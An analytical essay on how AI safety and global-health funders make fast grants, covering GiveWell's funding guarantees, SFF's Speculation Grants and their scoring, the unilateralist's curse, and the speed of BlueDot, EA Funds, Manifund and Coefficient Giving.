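In May 2025, GiveWell saw only a "moderate to low probability" that US money would return during the Cameroon campaign, according to its *Jhpiego — Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention Implementation in Cameroon*. The money returned in September, and these monthly terms limited the cost of GiveWell's pessimistic forecast.

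The guarantees still took a lot of work. The US had funded such campaigns in 11 countries. GiveWell ruled out one because it had less malaria, and held discussions about the other ten. Four of these recovered their US funding early, and the remaining six received guarantees. The staff made about 60 calls in three months and struggled to find out what the campaigns cost, because US contracts often combined them with other malaria work.

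GiveWell spent a long time designing loans, with help from lawyers, before deciding that they had no advantage over grants. In one country, somebody wrongly told a government official that GiveWell had already committed money. GiveWell had to correct the mistake, and the official had to backtrack with colleagues. A fund can reduce the risk of such misunderstandings by stating in its first email that a conversation is not a promise of funding.

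All the campaigns took place, more or less on time. Natalie Crispin, who led the work, accepts that nobody can know what would have happened without the money, but thinks saving even a small part of the campaigns would justify it. A rough calculation from GiveWell's figures for Cameroon supports this. The $4 million would meet GiveWell's usual standard if about a tenth of the children would have missed the drugs without it.

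A guarantee fails if it leads the other funder to hold back. In its model, GiveWell put the risk of displacing other money at zero because the charity would return any unspent funds. Getting unspent funds back protects a fund when the other money arrives, but not when the other funder holds back because it knows someone else will pay. GiveWell recognised this danger. It told US officials that its support was only a backstop, and in most places it kept the same charities so that the US could easily resume paying them. A smaller fund could also ask the other funder directly whether a guarantee would affect its decision.

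The fund must also make clear when the guarantee ends. It is safer to end it when the other funder's money reaches the charity's account than when a letter promises that money. Officials sometimes reversed their announcements, so a charity that lost its guarantee because of a letter might have had no money a week later. The fund should also check with the other funder, since a charity might be slow to report money that would end its monthly payments.

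If the original funder has permanently withdrawn, a guarantee becomes an ordinary grant paid in instalments. ALIMA was in roughly this position, and GiveWell had to be willing to pay for the whole year. A fund should therefore offer a guarantee only if it can afford to pay it in full.

### Paying the last 30%

Guarantees suit a project that is waiting for one large funder. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, and The Life You Can Save, which recommends effective charities, dealt with programmes that needed several donors. Many of these programmes could not operate below a minimum budget, and most donors could pay for only part of it. The two organisations ran a joint Rapid Response Fund, which raised and spent over $13 million before it closed in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *Rapid Response Fund*.

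Working with PRO, they offered to complete the budgets of selected projects. Donors made conditional commitments, and once others had contributed at least 70% of a project's budget, the fund would pay the final 30%. This made it less likely that an early donor would pay for a project that later closed because it couldn't raise the rest. The fund also didn't have to predict whether other donors would contribute, because it paid only if they did.

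The offer can fail because pledges arrive too slowly. If donors commit $100,000 a week to the $1 million project, it reaches 70% after seven weeks. A team with five weeks' money left would close with $500,000 in pledges and nothing from the fund. Projects were dropping off PRO's list in mid-2025 because they had run out of time. A fund making this offer should compare the likely date of the last pledge with the date staff will leave. It could also agree in advance on a smaller version of the project that can start with less money.

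A fixed threshold also causes trouble when a project nearly reaches it. If pledges stop at $650,000, the fund could save the project by adding $50,000 to its planned $300,000. But if the fund does this often, donors will learn they can give less and leave it to cover the difference.

Even when a project reaches 70%, the fund's money may not be needed. The same donors might have paid the whole $1 million, or the project might have run almost as well on $700,000. The fund learns that the donors value the project, but it still has to ask them what they would do without the match.

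The rule also favours projects that many donors already understand, such as vaccination. A new AI safety group whose work only one or two funders can judge might never reach 70%, however badly it needs the money. The fund could offer such a group the first 30% and help it approach other donors for the rest.

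## The Survival and Flourishing Fund: one person approves, a later round scores the choice

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which supports AI safety and other work on humanity's long-term survival, has authorised about 40 people to approve grants on their own. A new AI safety group that cannot win over many donors may still be able to convince one of them. Months after a grant, a panel evaluates the organisation, and SFF raises or cuts the approver's budget according to how highly the panel values the grant. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provides the money.

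SFF calls these payments Speculation Grants and its delegated approvers Speculators. The program began in 2022 with about 20 volunteers and $4 million, according to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*. The combined budget had grown to about $20 million by February 2025, when the fund last updated its page *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*. A typical Speculator has $400,000, but the average is around $500,000, so a few presumably have much more. Speculators recommend grants but never hold the money. SFF deducts each grant from that Speculator's budget in a spreadsheet.

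### A week at best, with no promised date

A Speculator can approve a grant as soon as a week after the request, but SFF does not promise a decision by any date. Some Speculators prefer to wait until applications for the next full round have closed, so that they can compare everyone who applied. A group that applied on 1 February 2026 could have waited until 6 May, the last day for approvals that counted towards that year's main round. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, according to SFF's rules for 2026. By comparison, a full round takes six to eight months.

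A group that hears nothing by the last approval date may still get a Speculation Grant later, so it never receives a clear refusal. A group with a fixed deadline should therefore keep approaching other funders while it waits.

Applicants in a hurry must provide "more information, not less", because a panel will later evaluate the same application in the full round. Fast Grants instead used a form that took less than half an hour. SFF's method gives the approver a complete plan to read and lets the panel check the approver's judgement. A group that would have applied to the full round anyway has little extra work to do, but a team with four days to comment on a draft law may not have time to write a full application. Before applying, independent researchers also need a charity to agree to receive the money for them.

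### How the later round scores an approver

Suppose a group receives a Speculation Grant of Y, and the next full round recommends that it should get Z in total. SFF subtracts the early grant, so the group's further payment is:

max(0, Z − Y)

If a group received $50,000 early and the panel later recommends $120,000, the group gets another $70,000, so the early grant only made some of the money arrive sooner. If the panel recommends only $30,000, the group gets nothing more but keeps the whole $50,000, which is $20,000 more than the panel thought it should have.

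SFF calculates the approver's score separately. In SFF's example, a Speculator called Alice has a budget of $200,000 and recommends $50,000 for the "Beta Institute", which leaves her with $150,000. In the next round, panel members estimate how much good each dollar would do, on a scale where the round's most valuable dollar is worth $1. If Alice is on the panel, SFF removes her ratings before scoring her grant. The other members value the $50,000 at $33,000, or 66 cents per dollar.

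Tallinn then decides how much to return to all the approvers together. In the example, he chooses three times the panel's total valuation of their grants, so Alice gets back 3 × $33,000, or $99,000. Her new budget is:

200,000 − 50,000 + 99,000 = $249,000

The result depends heavily on how much Tallinn chooses to return. If he returned only as much as the panel's valuation, Alice would end with $183,000, even though the panel rated her grant just as highly. With a multiplier of three, she gains from any grant that the panel values at more than 33 cents per dollar. Once Tallinn has set the total, the approvers also compete with each other, because a higher score for one leaves less for the rest.

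Alice can best increase her budget by predicting what the panel will like. She may also back projects she expects the panel to undervalue, and accept a smaller budget afterwards. She can't increase her budget by leaving it unspent. NSF's programme officers had no such incentive to spend, and they left most of their money for exploratory grants unused.

### A high score doesn't mean the grant was needed

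The panel's valuation mostly reflects the organisation and its plans. The published formula has no term for whether another funder would have paid, or for what the group would have lost by waiting. Panel members can allow for other donors when they judge how useful an extra dollar would be. But SFF calculates the score as if Tallinn were the only funder in the round, so the score is the same whether or not another funder in that round would have paid.

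Approvers can therefore score well with safe choices. Suppose one Speculator gives $50,000 to an established group with a year's savings, and another gives $50,000 to a new group that would otherwise close before the round ends. The panel values both grants at $33,000. SFF could instead multiply each valuation by a and l, the two factors that measure necessity:

| | Established group | New group |
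|---|---|---|
| Panel's valuation | $33,000 | $33,000 |
| Chance that nobody else pays in time (a) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Share of value lost by waiting (l) | 0.1 | 1 |
| Returned to the approver by SFF's method | $99,000 | $99,000 |
| Returned if the valuation is multiplied by a × l | $11,600 | $186,400 |

The approver could write down both estimates in a few minutes when making the grant. The panel could revise them months later, when it may know whether another donor's money arrived or the deadline moved. The estimates would still be guesses, but approvers would have a reason to ask about other funders before paying.

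### What happened when claiming urgency was free

Oliver Habryka, who helped to design Speculation Grants, tried in 2023 to make a whole grant round faster. *Launching Lightspeed Grants* (Habryka, 2023) announced a round with a $5 million budget, an application meant to take one or two hours, and an answer within 60 days. Applicants who wanted an answer within 14 days could tick a box and briefly explain why. SFF's Speculators would consider these requests and fund grants from their existing budgets.

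Habryka told applicants that ticking the box had no downside, but asked them to tick it only if they would benefit substantially from a faster answer. In the comments, Habryka also recommended the fast option to people who were unsure whether they would go ahead or were applying with several projects, so a ticked box did not necessarily mean that an applicant faced a deadline.

Applications closed on 6 July. Lightspeed received about 600 requests, and more than 200 applicants, roughly a third, had asked to be considered for both a fast grant and the full round. On 29 July, Lightspeed emailed them to say that the time for fast grants was over and that they would probably hear on 14 August. When that email went out, even those who had applied on the last day had waited 23 days.

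A few false claims of urgency do little harm, but many can keep approvers from reaching urgent applications in time. Suppose 60 of 200 fast-track applicants have real deadlines, and the approvers can read only 60 applications in two weeks. If they pick at random, they will reach about 18 of the urgent ones. If the fund requires a dated document, such as a consultation notice, and this leaves 80 applicants, including all the urgent ones, they will reach about 45. A fund could also limit fast grants to three months' costs, which would still help a team about to miss payroll but would make the fast track less attractive to applicants without real deadlines.

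SFF has made requests for fast grants less informative by automatically including one in every application to a full round. In early 2023, the *SFF-2023-H1 Grant Round Application Announcement* described a Speculation Grant as an optional advance of up to $200,000 from each approver, open to people who applied at least a week before the deadline. Now a group normally needs to receive a Speculation Grant to be sure of consideration in the full round. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, but this is not an approval rate, because groups that failed to get one rarely reached evaluation.

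Many Speculation Grants now seem to serve more as a way into the later round than as emergency funding. Of the 71 recipients listed in Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), 42 had received $20,000 or less in Speculation Grants. Longview Philanthropy, for example, got $10,000 before being recommended for $522,000 in the round. Through these small grants, the approvers do a useful first screening of applicants, but each grant takes time they could have spent on a group with a deadline.

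Lightspeed dealt more directly with the question of who else would pay. Habryka wanted to end "donor-chicken", in which each donor waits to see whether another will fund a project. If four evaluators each assigned $1,000 to the same group, the software counted a single $1,000 and returned $750 to each evaluator to spend elsewhere, so none of them had to wait to see what the others would do.

The software could not fully prevent overlap with grants that Speculators had already made. Orthogonal, an AI safety research group, received a $275,000 Speculation Grant in 2023, and Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) deducted the early grant only from the second of Lightspeed's two instalments. Orthogonal was therefore due $713,000 in total, $220,000 more than Lightspeed's evaluators had recommended, even though most of the money came from the same donor.

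### The most optimistic of 40 people decides

When any one of 40 people can approve a grant, an applicant needs to convince only the most enthusiastic. This is the unilateralist's curse at work inside a single fund. Bostrom and colleagues model it by giving each person an estimate equal to the project's true value plus a random error. If each has a chance p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that at least one of N people approves it is:

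1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve and the project's true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors, each approver has a 16% chance of judging the project worthwhile.

| People who can each approve it alone | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 40 | 99.9% |

The risk shown for SFF in the last row is too high, because it was calculated as if all 40 Speculators read every application and judged it independently. In practice only a few may read any given application, and people in the same circles tend to make the same mistakes.

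Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of the 1969 sale of oil leases in northern Alaska, in which the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. In other cases from the review, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit. A sensible bidder offers less when there are more rivals, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend similar caution for approvers. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should approve any project with an estimated value above zero, but if there are four possible approvers, each should require an estimate at least one standard deviation above zero.

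The online essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* disputes that this is a serious problem. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people who defied the majority, though they suspect that the successes are better remembered than the failures. SFF's full rounds also favour projects that at least one panel member is excited about. Relying on one person's enthusiasm may be right for a small, unusual research project, since a failure usually wastes only the grant.

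Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often limit the harm from the curse. A chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to detect such dangers. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and names future AI as an example of all three. An AI safety fund should therefore worry less about a weak research plan than about a proposal to publish a dangerous technique that no regulator will review.

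The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied the same trade-off without assuming that approvers are too keen. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) compares two reviewers who can each approve a project with two who must both agree. If a reviewer approves a project with probability p, the first arrangement accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and the second with probability p². Suppose each reviewer approves 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, and half of all applications are good:

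| | Either can approve | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects approved | 97% | 71% |
| Bad projects approved | 29% | 3% |
| Average gain per application if a good project gains $300,000 and a bad one loses $100,000 | $131,000 | $105,000 |
| Average gain per application if a good project gains $100,000 and a bad one loses $300,000 | $5,000 | $31,000 |

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1984) thought the conditions that favour separate approvers were more plausible. A second opinion also takes time, which *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) lists as a well-known drawback of committees. But Sah and Stiglitz were writing about economies in general, and the last row shows how the answer changes when a bad project can do serious harm. So a fund could let one person approve ordinary projects and require two people to approve projects that might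 endanger others.

### Safeguards that need not slow the grant

If SFF adopted such a rule, it should choose the second person itself. In the example with 40 approvers, the chance that at least two of them would like the harmful project is 99%, so an approver free to look for a supporter would nearly always find one. If the fund assigns a second reviewer at random, the chance of approval falls to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues imagine letting only the tallest person decide, to show that even an arbitrary rule can remove the group's bias. A rota would also remove it.

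SFF expects its Speculators to notify each other of their decisions. This should keep two of them from funding the same thing, but a notice sent after the decision may come too late to stop a harmful grant. Since payment commonly takes up to a month, SFF could give the other Speculators two days to object while it prepares the transfer. This usually wouldn't delay the money.

Speculators would also benefit from seeing each other's refusals. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the problem shrinks when people learn from what others do. An approver who sees that nobody has funded a project needs to know whether other speculators rejected it or never reviewed it. The approver could check this quickly in a shared log that gives a one-line reason for each refusal.

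SFF's scoring should make approvers more careful, but it may also encourage grants that risk serious harm. The published formula sets a maximum value for a grant and mentions no negative scores. Suppose a $50,000 grant has an even chance of being worth the full $50,000 or of doing $250,000 of harm. On average it does $100,000 of net harm. But if the worst score is zero and the multiplier is three, the approver's budget gets back $75,000 on average, $25,000 more than the grant. SFF could correct this by allowing negative scores or by requiring a second reviewer for such grants.

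SFF also needs a rule on conflicts of interest. Habryka is a Speculator and heads Lightcone Infrastructure, which received a $420,000 Speculation Grant in 2024. The public list does not name approvers, so it is unclear whether Habryka approved this grant. SFF's description of the programme includes a rule against approvers scoring their own grants, but none on approving grants to their own employers. SFF could bar Speculators from approving such grants and send the requests to another Speculator, who could decide just as quickly.

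### What the published results show

SFF publishes many of its Speculation Grants next to the amounts that the panel later recommended. If the most optimistic person tends to decide, some grants should be larger than the panel would have chosen. In 2024, seven of the 71 listed recipients had received more than the panel recommended. The excess was $0.85 million, about 18% of the $4.84 million that all 71 recipients had received. The largest gap was for an Australian National University laboratory, which received $480,000 before the panel recommended $32,000. In 2025, according to SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the excess was $0.59 million, about 9% of the money already paid out.

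These percentages are probably too low. In both years, SFF's total for the excess matches the sum for the seven listed organisations that received too much, so it excludes any group that got a Speculation Grant but no recommendation. The approver and the panel disagreed most about those groups.

The panel may recommend little because it thinks poorly of the project or because it thinks the group already has enough money, so a low recommendation does not prove that a grant was bad. In 2023, SFF's panel recommended nothing for Orthogonal, but it had seen Lightspeed's recommendation of $493,000 before deciding. The low figure for SERI MATS, a training programme, is harder to explain this way. It had received $885,000, while SFF's panel and Lightspeed together recommended about $346,000. Panels also change from year to year, though the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute received far more than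 the panel recommended in both 2024 and 2025.

The lists do not show what the projects achieved or whether they were urgent. Nearly every entry gives the purpose as "general support", without a deadline or the dates of the request and payment. SFF could easily add those dates. It could also compare groups approved within a few weeks with similar groups that waited until after the application deadline, and ask both sets what they had lost by then, including staff and cancelled work. If the groups that waited had lost very little, most of the early approvals could have waited too.

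## AI safety funders that decide faster: BlueDot, EA Funds and Coefficient Giving

Several other AI safety funders advertise speed, but few publish the dates needed to check this. The quickest make small grants, where a mistake wastes little money. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, offers up to $20,000 for living costs, computing, events or travel that would help someone make progress on AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot's *Rapid Grants* describes a form that takes about 15 minutes and a decision that takes five days on average. By November 2026 the programme had awarded $4.3 million in 1,359 grants, averaging about $3,200.

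### What BlueDot's bottleneck test can show

BlueDot Impact's early grants were smaller still. When it announced an expansion of the programme, it had made 77, worth just over $50,000 in total. Most went to people from its own courses, typically for a few hundred dollars of computing time. With the expansion, it raised the limit to $10,000 and restated that applicants needed concrete work in progress, a specific cost that was the bottleneck, and a reason to believe the work mattered for making AI go well.

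A fund can't afford to do much checking on grants this small. Suppose a thorough investigation takes ten hours and an evaluator's time costs $60 an hour. That $600 would almost double the cost of a $650 grant but add only 3% to that of a $20,000 grant. BlueDot therefore expected to phone only some of the people who asked for more than $5,000.

A project passes the bottleneck test if it lacks something money can buy. A researcher who has written the code for an experiment but needs $400 of computing time passes easily, and BlueDot can confirm the price in a minute. But the grant may still be unnecessary, because the researcher might pay from savings, ask a supervisor or get free credits from an AI company, and might lose nothing by running the experiment next month. BlueDot would learn more by asking what the applicant will do next week if it rejects the application.

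If half the people who receive $400 would have found the money anyway, BlueDot spends $800 for each experiment it makes possible, which may still be good value. If the same were true of $20,000 grants for living costs, each additional project would cost $40,000, and it would be worth making a phone call to check whether the applicant needs the grant.

Work in progress can even suggest that a grant is unnecessary. It shows that the applicant is capable, but also that the project has got this far without BlueDot's money. BlueDot sometimes approached people and suggested they apply for funding for work they were already doing. A grant may have let them work faster, but they had some means of continuing without it. Fast Grants had the same problem because it also required projects to be under way.

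BlueDot has since loosened its criteria. It now looks for a worthwhile direction, evidence that the applicant can make progress, and "a clear role for funding", and it accepts people who want time to explore something new. Money may matter more to someone who hasn't started, but it is harder to check whether they need the grant. A funder can compare a computing bill with a price list, but someone who wants three months to explore an idea may not know what they would do without the money.

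BlueDot makes enough small grants that it could measure how often its money is needed. Suppose it has 200 applications that are too close to rank, and it funds 100 of them chosen at random. If 80 of the funded projects and 50 of the others are finished three months later, about 30 projects were finished because of the grants. At $3,200 a grant, BlueDot would have spent about $10,700 for each additional finished project. It already asks grantees for a short report within 60 days of finishing, so it would only need to ask the applicants it refused a similar question.

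The five days cover only the decision. A successful applicant then submits a claim, and BlueDot pays a lump sum after any necessary checks. BlueDot also publishes a list of more than 20 countries where it cannot send money, including India and China, so applicants there can find out before applying and BlueDot doesn't spend time on grants it can't pay.

### EA Funds closes one fund and opens another

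EA Funds had to rebuild its process from scratch. Its Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made more than 820 grants between 2017 and August 2026, worth just under $35 million in total, or about $43,000 each on average. The fund struggled to answer applicants on time as it grew, and its managers then closed it.

Most of the managers were part-time and also ran organisations or did research. In its closing notice, the LTFF defends this arrangement, arguing that people who do the work themselves may notice important ideas that a full-time grantmaker would miss. But the fund's head concedes that the small grants the LTFF specialised in benefit from dedicated staff, who can work through applications and coordinate with the people handling payments.

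Some kinds of grant also caused delays that extra readers would not have removed. Many of the grants that most excited the fund's head went to individuals, companies or work close to political advocacy. These took a disproportionate amount of time and created legal risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that houses EA Funds. The head gradually began to choose which grants to consider based on what the charity could handle. A fund that expects to pay individuals at short notice should therefore have a lawyer draft the agreement before anyone applies.

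The replacement, the Transformative AI Fund, has a full-time head, Lowe Lundin, and planned to hire a second full-time grantmaker. It has the same host and expects to make some of the same awkward grants, though the host is working on simpler procedures. EA Funds calls quick and reliable answers one of its top priorities. It declined to publish targets until it was confident of meeting them, and warned that the first few months would be slower.

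That is more honest than promising 14 days and taking 40. But a team whose money runs out in three weeks can't tell whether to apply or to spend the time applying to another funder. EA Funds could tell such applicants within two days whether it expects to decide before their deadline, without promising anything to other applicants.

The new fund also started with little money, about $0.9 million from the LTFF's managers. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000 a grant, with applications always open. The starting money would pay for six grants at the top of that range, or 21 of the LTFF's average size. EA Funds is trying to raise more. Giving What We Can's donor page, *Effective Altruism Funds*, lists the fund but does not recommend it, because Giving What We Can has not yet evaluated it.

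EA Funds has promised a first quarterly report, with figures on its performance, before the end of 2026. A median response time would not show how long the slowest decisions took. If nine applicants hear in 20 days and the tenth in 200, the median is 20 days, although the tenth may have missed a deadline by months. A better figure would be the share of applicants with a documented deadline who got an answer before it. The total should include applicants who were refused or gave up waiting.

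The LTFF's managers kept control of the other three-quarters of its balance, about $2.8 million. They planned to spend much of it through Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka's organisation launched in 2026 using the software behind SFF's rounds. Funders who want to support the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away in total. If one is giving $1 million and another $3 million, they pay $25,000 and $75,000 towards a $100,000 grant, so neither gains by waiting for the other to go first.

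Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* describes a form with four required sections that applicants can keep editing after they submit it. A group can therefore add a new deadline, or remove a request that another donor has met. The LTFF also forwarded almost all the applications it had permission to share, so those applicants didn't have to fill in a second form. But Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* says that grants are made in rounds, which the organisers expected to hold about every three months. Lightcone Commons has decided the grants in its first round. A group that applies just after a round closes may wait nearly three months for the next one.

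### Small grants from people with a budget of their own

Manifund, a charity that runs a public website for funding projects, avoids rounds through "regranting", in which a donor gives budgets to several people, each of whom can then decide on grants, much as SFF's Speculators do. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million from 22 regrantors. It also gives the amount, month and donor for each of the 146 grants made between April 2025 and June 2026, with reasons for the larger ones.

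Judging by their titles and descriptions, only 12 of the 146 grants were for emergencies, bridge funding or urgent needs. They came to about $284,000, or a seventh of the money. Most of that went to two groups. Apart Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, warned that its funding would end in June 2025, and four regrantors gave it $115,000 that month. Lyptus Research, a new group in Sydney, received $150,000 of bridge funding from a single regrantor in April 2026.

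The regrantor who gave Apart $100,000 published a reason based on the quality of its work, but didn't say whether other donors would have stepped in. Neel Nanda did address this for his $60,000 grant to a blogging fellowship, writing that the fellowship had "fallen through the cracks of the existing funding ecosystem" and concluding that the gap was not a sign that other funders had looked and found a problem. A regrantor can write such a sentence in a minute, and anyone who knows that another funder refused can correct it.

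The smallest entries show that grants for the same purpose can differ greatly in how much they are needed. One person received $500 of emergency travel money to attend a conference in New York. Another received $1,000 in November 2025, under the title "Retroactive", for presenting a poster at a workshop. The presentation had already happened, so the second grant cannot have made it possible. At most, the grant may encourage other people to travel first and hope for a refund.

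In July 2026 three of Manifund's regrantors also judged a $1 million round for grantmaking.ai, a new website meant to list everything in AI safety that needs money. According to Manifund's *grantmaking ai*, projects could get $5,000 to $50,000, with a priority deadline of 13 July and final decisions by 28 July. Someone who applied on the deadline should have heard within 15 days, though late applicants competed for the remaining money. The organisers hoped to give out about $1 million a month if the first round went well.

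Two of the round's rules make it easier to judge whether a grant was needed. Grantees had to report any other funding they received during the round, so reviewers could notice when other funders were already filling a gap. Most of each application was also public, so outsiders can ask rejected applicants whether they did the work anyway, which nobody could do with Fast Grants.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) works on a larger scale and publishes less. According to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, Zhang has run the fund since September 2023 with money pooled from several donors. Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* reports that it has raised more than $30 million, made more than 150 commitments, and is designed to be fast. Manifund, which is well placed to judge because it has handled 46 of AISTOF's grants, recommends both AISTOF and BlueDot to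 applicants for their speed. However, neither Manifund nor AISTOF has published how long AISTOF's applicants wait.

Leo Gao, a donor, asked Manifund for help with logistics, wrote a short plan, and opened a programme of $10,000 grants the same day. By that summer Gao had made ten grants. This is a sensible way to give away $100,000, but Gao could start so quickly because Manifund had already built a system for paying people.

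Larger grants usually take longer, even when the funder is trying to be quick. Astralis Foundation's call for proposals *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, which closed in October 2026, offered an application that took under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks.

| Funder | Usual grant | Published time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot | Up to $20,000 | About 5 days on average |
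| Manifund's grantmaking.ai round | $5,000–50,000 | Within 15 days of the priority deadline |
| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund | $10,000–150,000 | No target yet |
| Astralis Foundation's call of October 2026 | $100,000–2 million | First reply within 4 weeks, decision within 8 |

### A government scheme with "fast" in its name

On 22 May 2024 the British government announced "fast grants" for systemic AI safety, meaning research on how society can withstand AI's risks as well as on the models themselves. Applications were not yet open, but the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) said the institute would "shortly" invite proposals and expected to make about 20 exploratory grants. Applicants had to be based in the UK and have a host organisation that could receive the money.

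The institute later became the AI Security Institute, and its *Grants* page reports that it selected 20 projects and that work on them has begun. The page gives no award dates, but it advertises a webinar for June 2025, so the projects were probably under way within about a year of the announcement. The institute may have judged the applications quickly once it had them, but a researcher who heard about the scheme in May 2024 and needed money that summer would have had to find it elsewhere.

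The announcement did not require projects to be urgent, and "fast" seems to have described the procedure. The institute's next scheme, the Challenge Fund, is however meant for research that would not happen without its money, though the applicant has to make that claim and the institute has to find a way to check it. The fund normally pays in arrears but may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, which could keep a team with no savings running.

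### Coefficient Giving removes signatures

Coefficient Giving has sped up while giving away far more. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

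At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delay, especially for grants that are clearly good enough. Its most prominent example is an initial $10 million grant, which it approved 12 days after the first conversation. The grant will help Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, set up an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

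Sah and Stiglitz's model gives a rough idea of what a funder risks by dropping a signature. Suppose that three people used to have to agree and now only two do, and that each approves 84% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, independently of the others:

| | Three must approve | Two must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Good projects approved | 59% | 71% |
| Bad projects approved | 0.4% | 2.6% |

If half of all applications are good, a third signature is worth requiring only if the harm from a bad project is more than about five times the benefit from a good one. Counting the third person's time would raise that threshold. By this measure, Coefficient Giving was probably right to drop the third signature for most research grants, though not for projects that could spread a dangerous technique.

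Coefficient Giving can approve a grant in 12 days, but this example doesn't show how long an ordinary applicant should expect to wait. Coefficient Giving chose the example itself, and a Fields medallist's mathematical ability takes no time to check. The 12 days also exclude the wait for payment after approval. In 2024 that wait was 22 days for the median US nonprofit, which would bring the total to 34, and a new institute may first have to find a legal entity to receive the grant. The announcement doesn't include a deadline, so the grant may not have been urgent.

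Coefficient Giving also now makes larger grants to teams it trusts, a change that may help established groups more. Its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They also recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. With their salaries covered, such groups can start urgent work without a new grant.

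### Why staff time is still the limit

Coefficient Giving says staff time is still its main constraint. In a May 2026 recruitment post, it estimated that a new AI grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in their first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It expected that money to go unspent for another year if it hired one person fewer. It had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and it often hires fewer people than planned.

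Funders short of staff time neglect small requests first. If an investigation takes 50 hours whatever the size of the grant, each hour accounts for $200,000 of a $10 million grant but only $1,000 of a $50,000 grant. A large funder can reasonably decline even an excellent small grant, which leaves room for BlueDot and the Transformative AI Fund.

Coefficient Giving has also chosen to spend more staff time on the slowest kind of grantmaking, which is deciding which organisations should exist and persuading people to start them. This takes far more work per dollar than answering applications, and staff closed an open call for proposals to make time for it. The funder may therefore have become faster for people it seeks out but less accessible to groups that approach it with a deadline.

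Scott Alexander, a blogger who has evaluated grants for SFF, questioned the shortage in a comment on the recruitment post. He said he could name five organisations, including METR and Apollo, that could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't fund them. He pointed out that SFF's temporary evaluators work for a month or two and move millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that either the work is easy enough for Coefficient Giving to do too, or SFF is doing it badly.

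The reply gave several reasons why a good group might still be short of money. They are useful to any fund that hears that Coefficient Giving has not paid:

| Why the group still has a gap | What it means for a rapid-response fund |
|---|---|
| It wants to rely less on Coefficient Giving | The gap is partly a choice, and Coefficient Giving might still pay in an emergency |
| More spending would help, but not enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard | Coefficient Giving will probably not pay, and the fund should ask whether its own standard is lower |
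| It found a use for more money soon after its last grant | Coefficient Giving may pay at the next renewal, so the fund should ask for the date |
| It is waiting in the queue | The money may come too late, so a bridge grant or guarantee could help |
| Coefficient Giving has just approved a grant, and the news hasn't spread | This is a false alarm |

All five groups look alike from the outside, and each could truthfully say that it needs money. A funder could tell them apart in minutes by phoning Coefficient Giving. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving routinely tell SFF which reason applies to each applicant. This would take Coefficient Giving's staff some time, but much less than a second investigation at SFF, and they could do the same for other funds if applicants gave permission.

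The reply also weakens the case that every fund needs more full-time experts. Coefficient Giving expected its new staff to spend much of their time on strategy and finding founders, whereas SFF's evaluators mostly respond to applications. A rapid-response fund also responds to applications, so it may manage with experienced people who each give it a few days a month, if they agree in advance to answer urgent requests when they arrive.

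The LTFF's former head doubts that a shortage of evaluation time is the main obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and thinks the field is shorter of people who notice important ideas that others miss. A funder can lack both, but only a lack of evaluation time would make it too slow to help an applicant who has to make payroll next Friday. AI tools may take over some of the reading, though a fund can't use them to learn what another donor privately intends.

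Money could become the tighter limit again. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely it is that the leading AI companies will lose 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's Claude and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that the field's largest donors, including Jaan Tallinn, have much of their wealth in AI. If so, such a crash could leave many groups without funding in the same month and also make the donors behind the rapid-response funds poorer. A fund that wants to help in a crash should hold its reserve in cash rather than in AI shares or donors' promises.

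### Known people and unwritten criteria

Fast funders save time by backing people they already know. BlueDot tells applicants that they are more likely to succeed if they have taken or taught its courses or are active in the field. The largest regrantor-backed project on Manifund's list since April 2025 is Forethought, a research group that received $365,000 from five people. The person who gave the most had asked Forethought to apply. When Coefficient Giving said it had hired several grantmakers straight out of university, a reader replied that all of them had studied at Harvard or Oxford.

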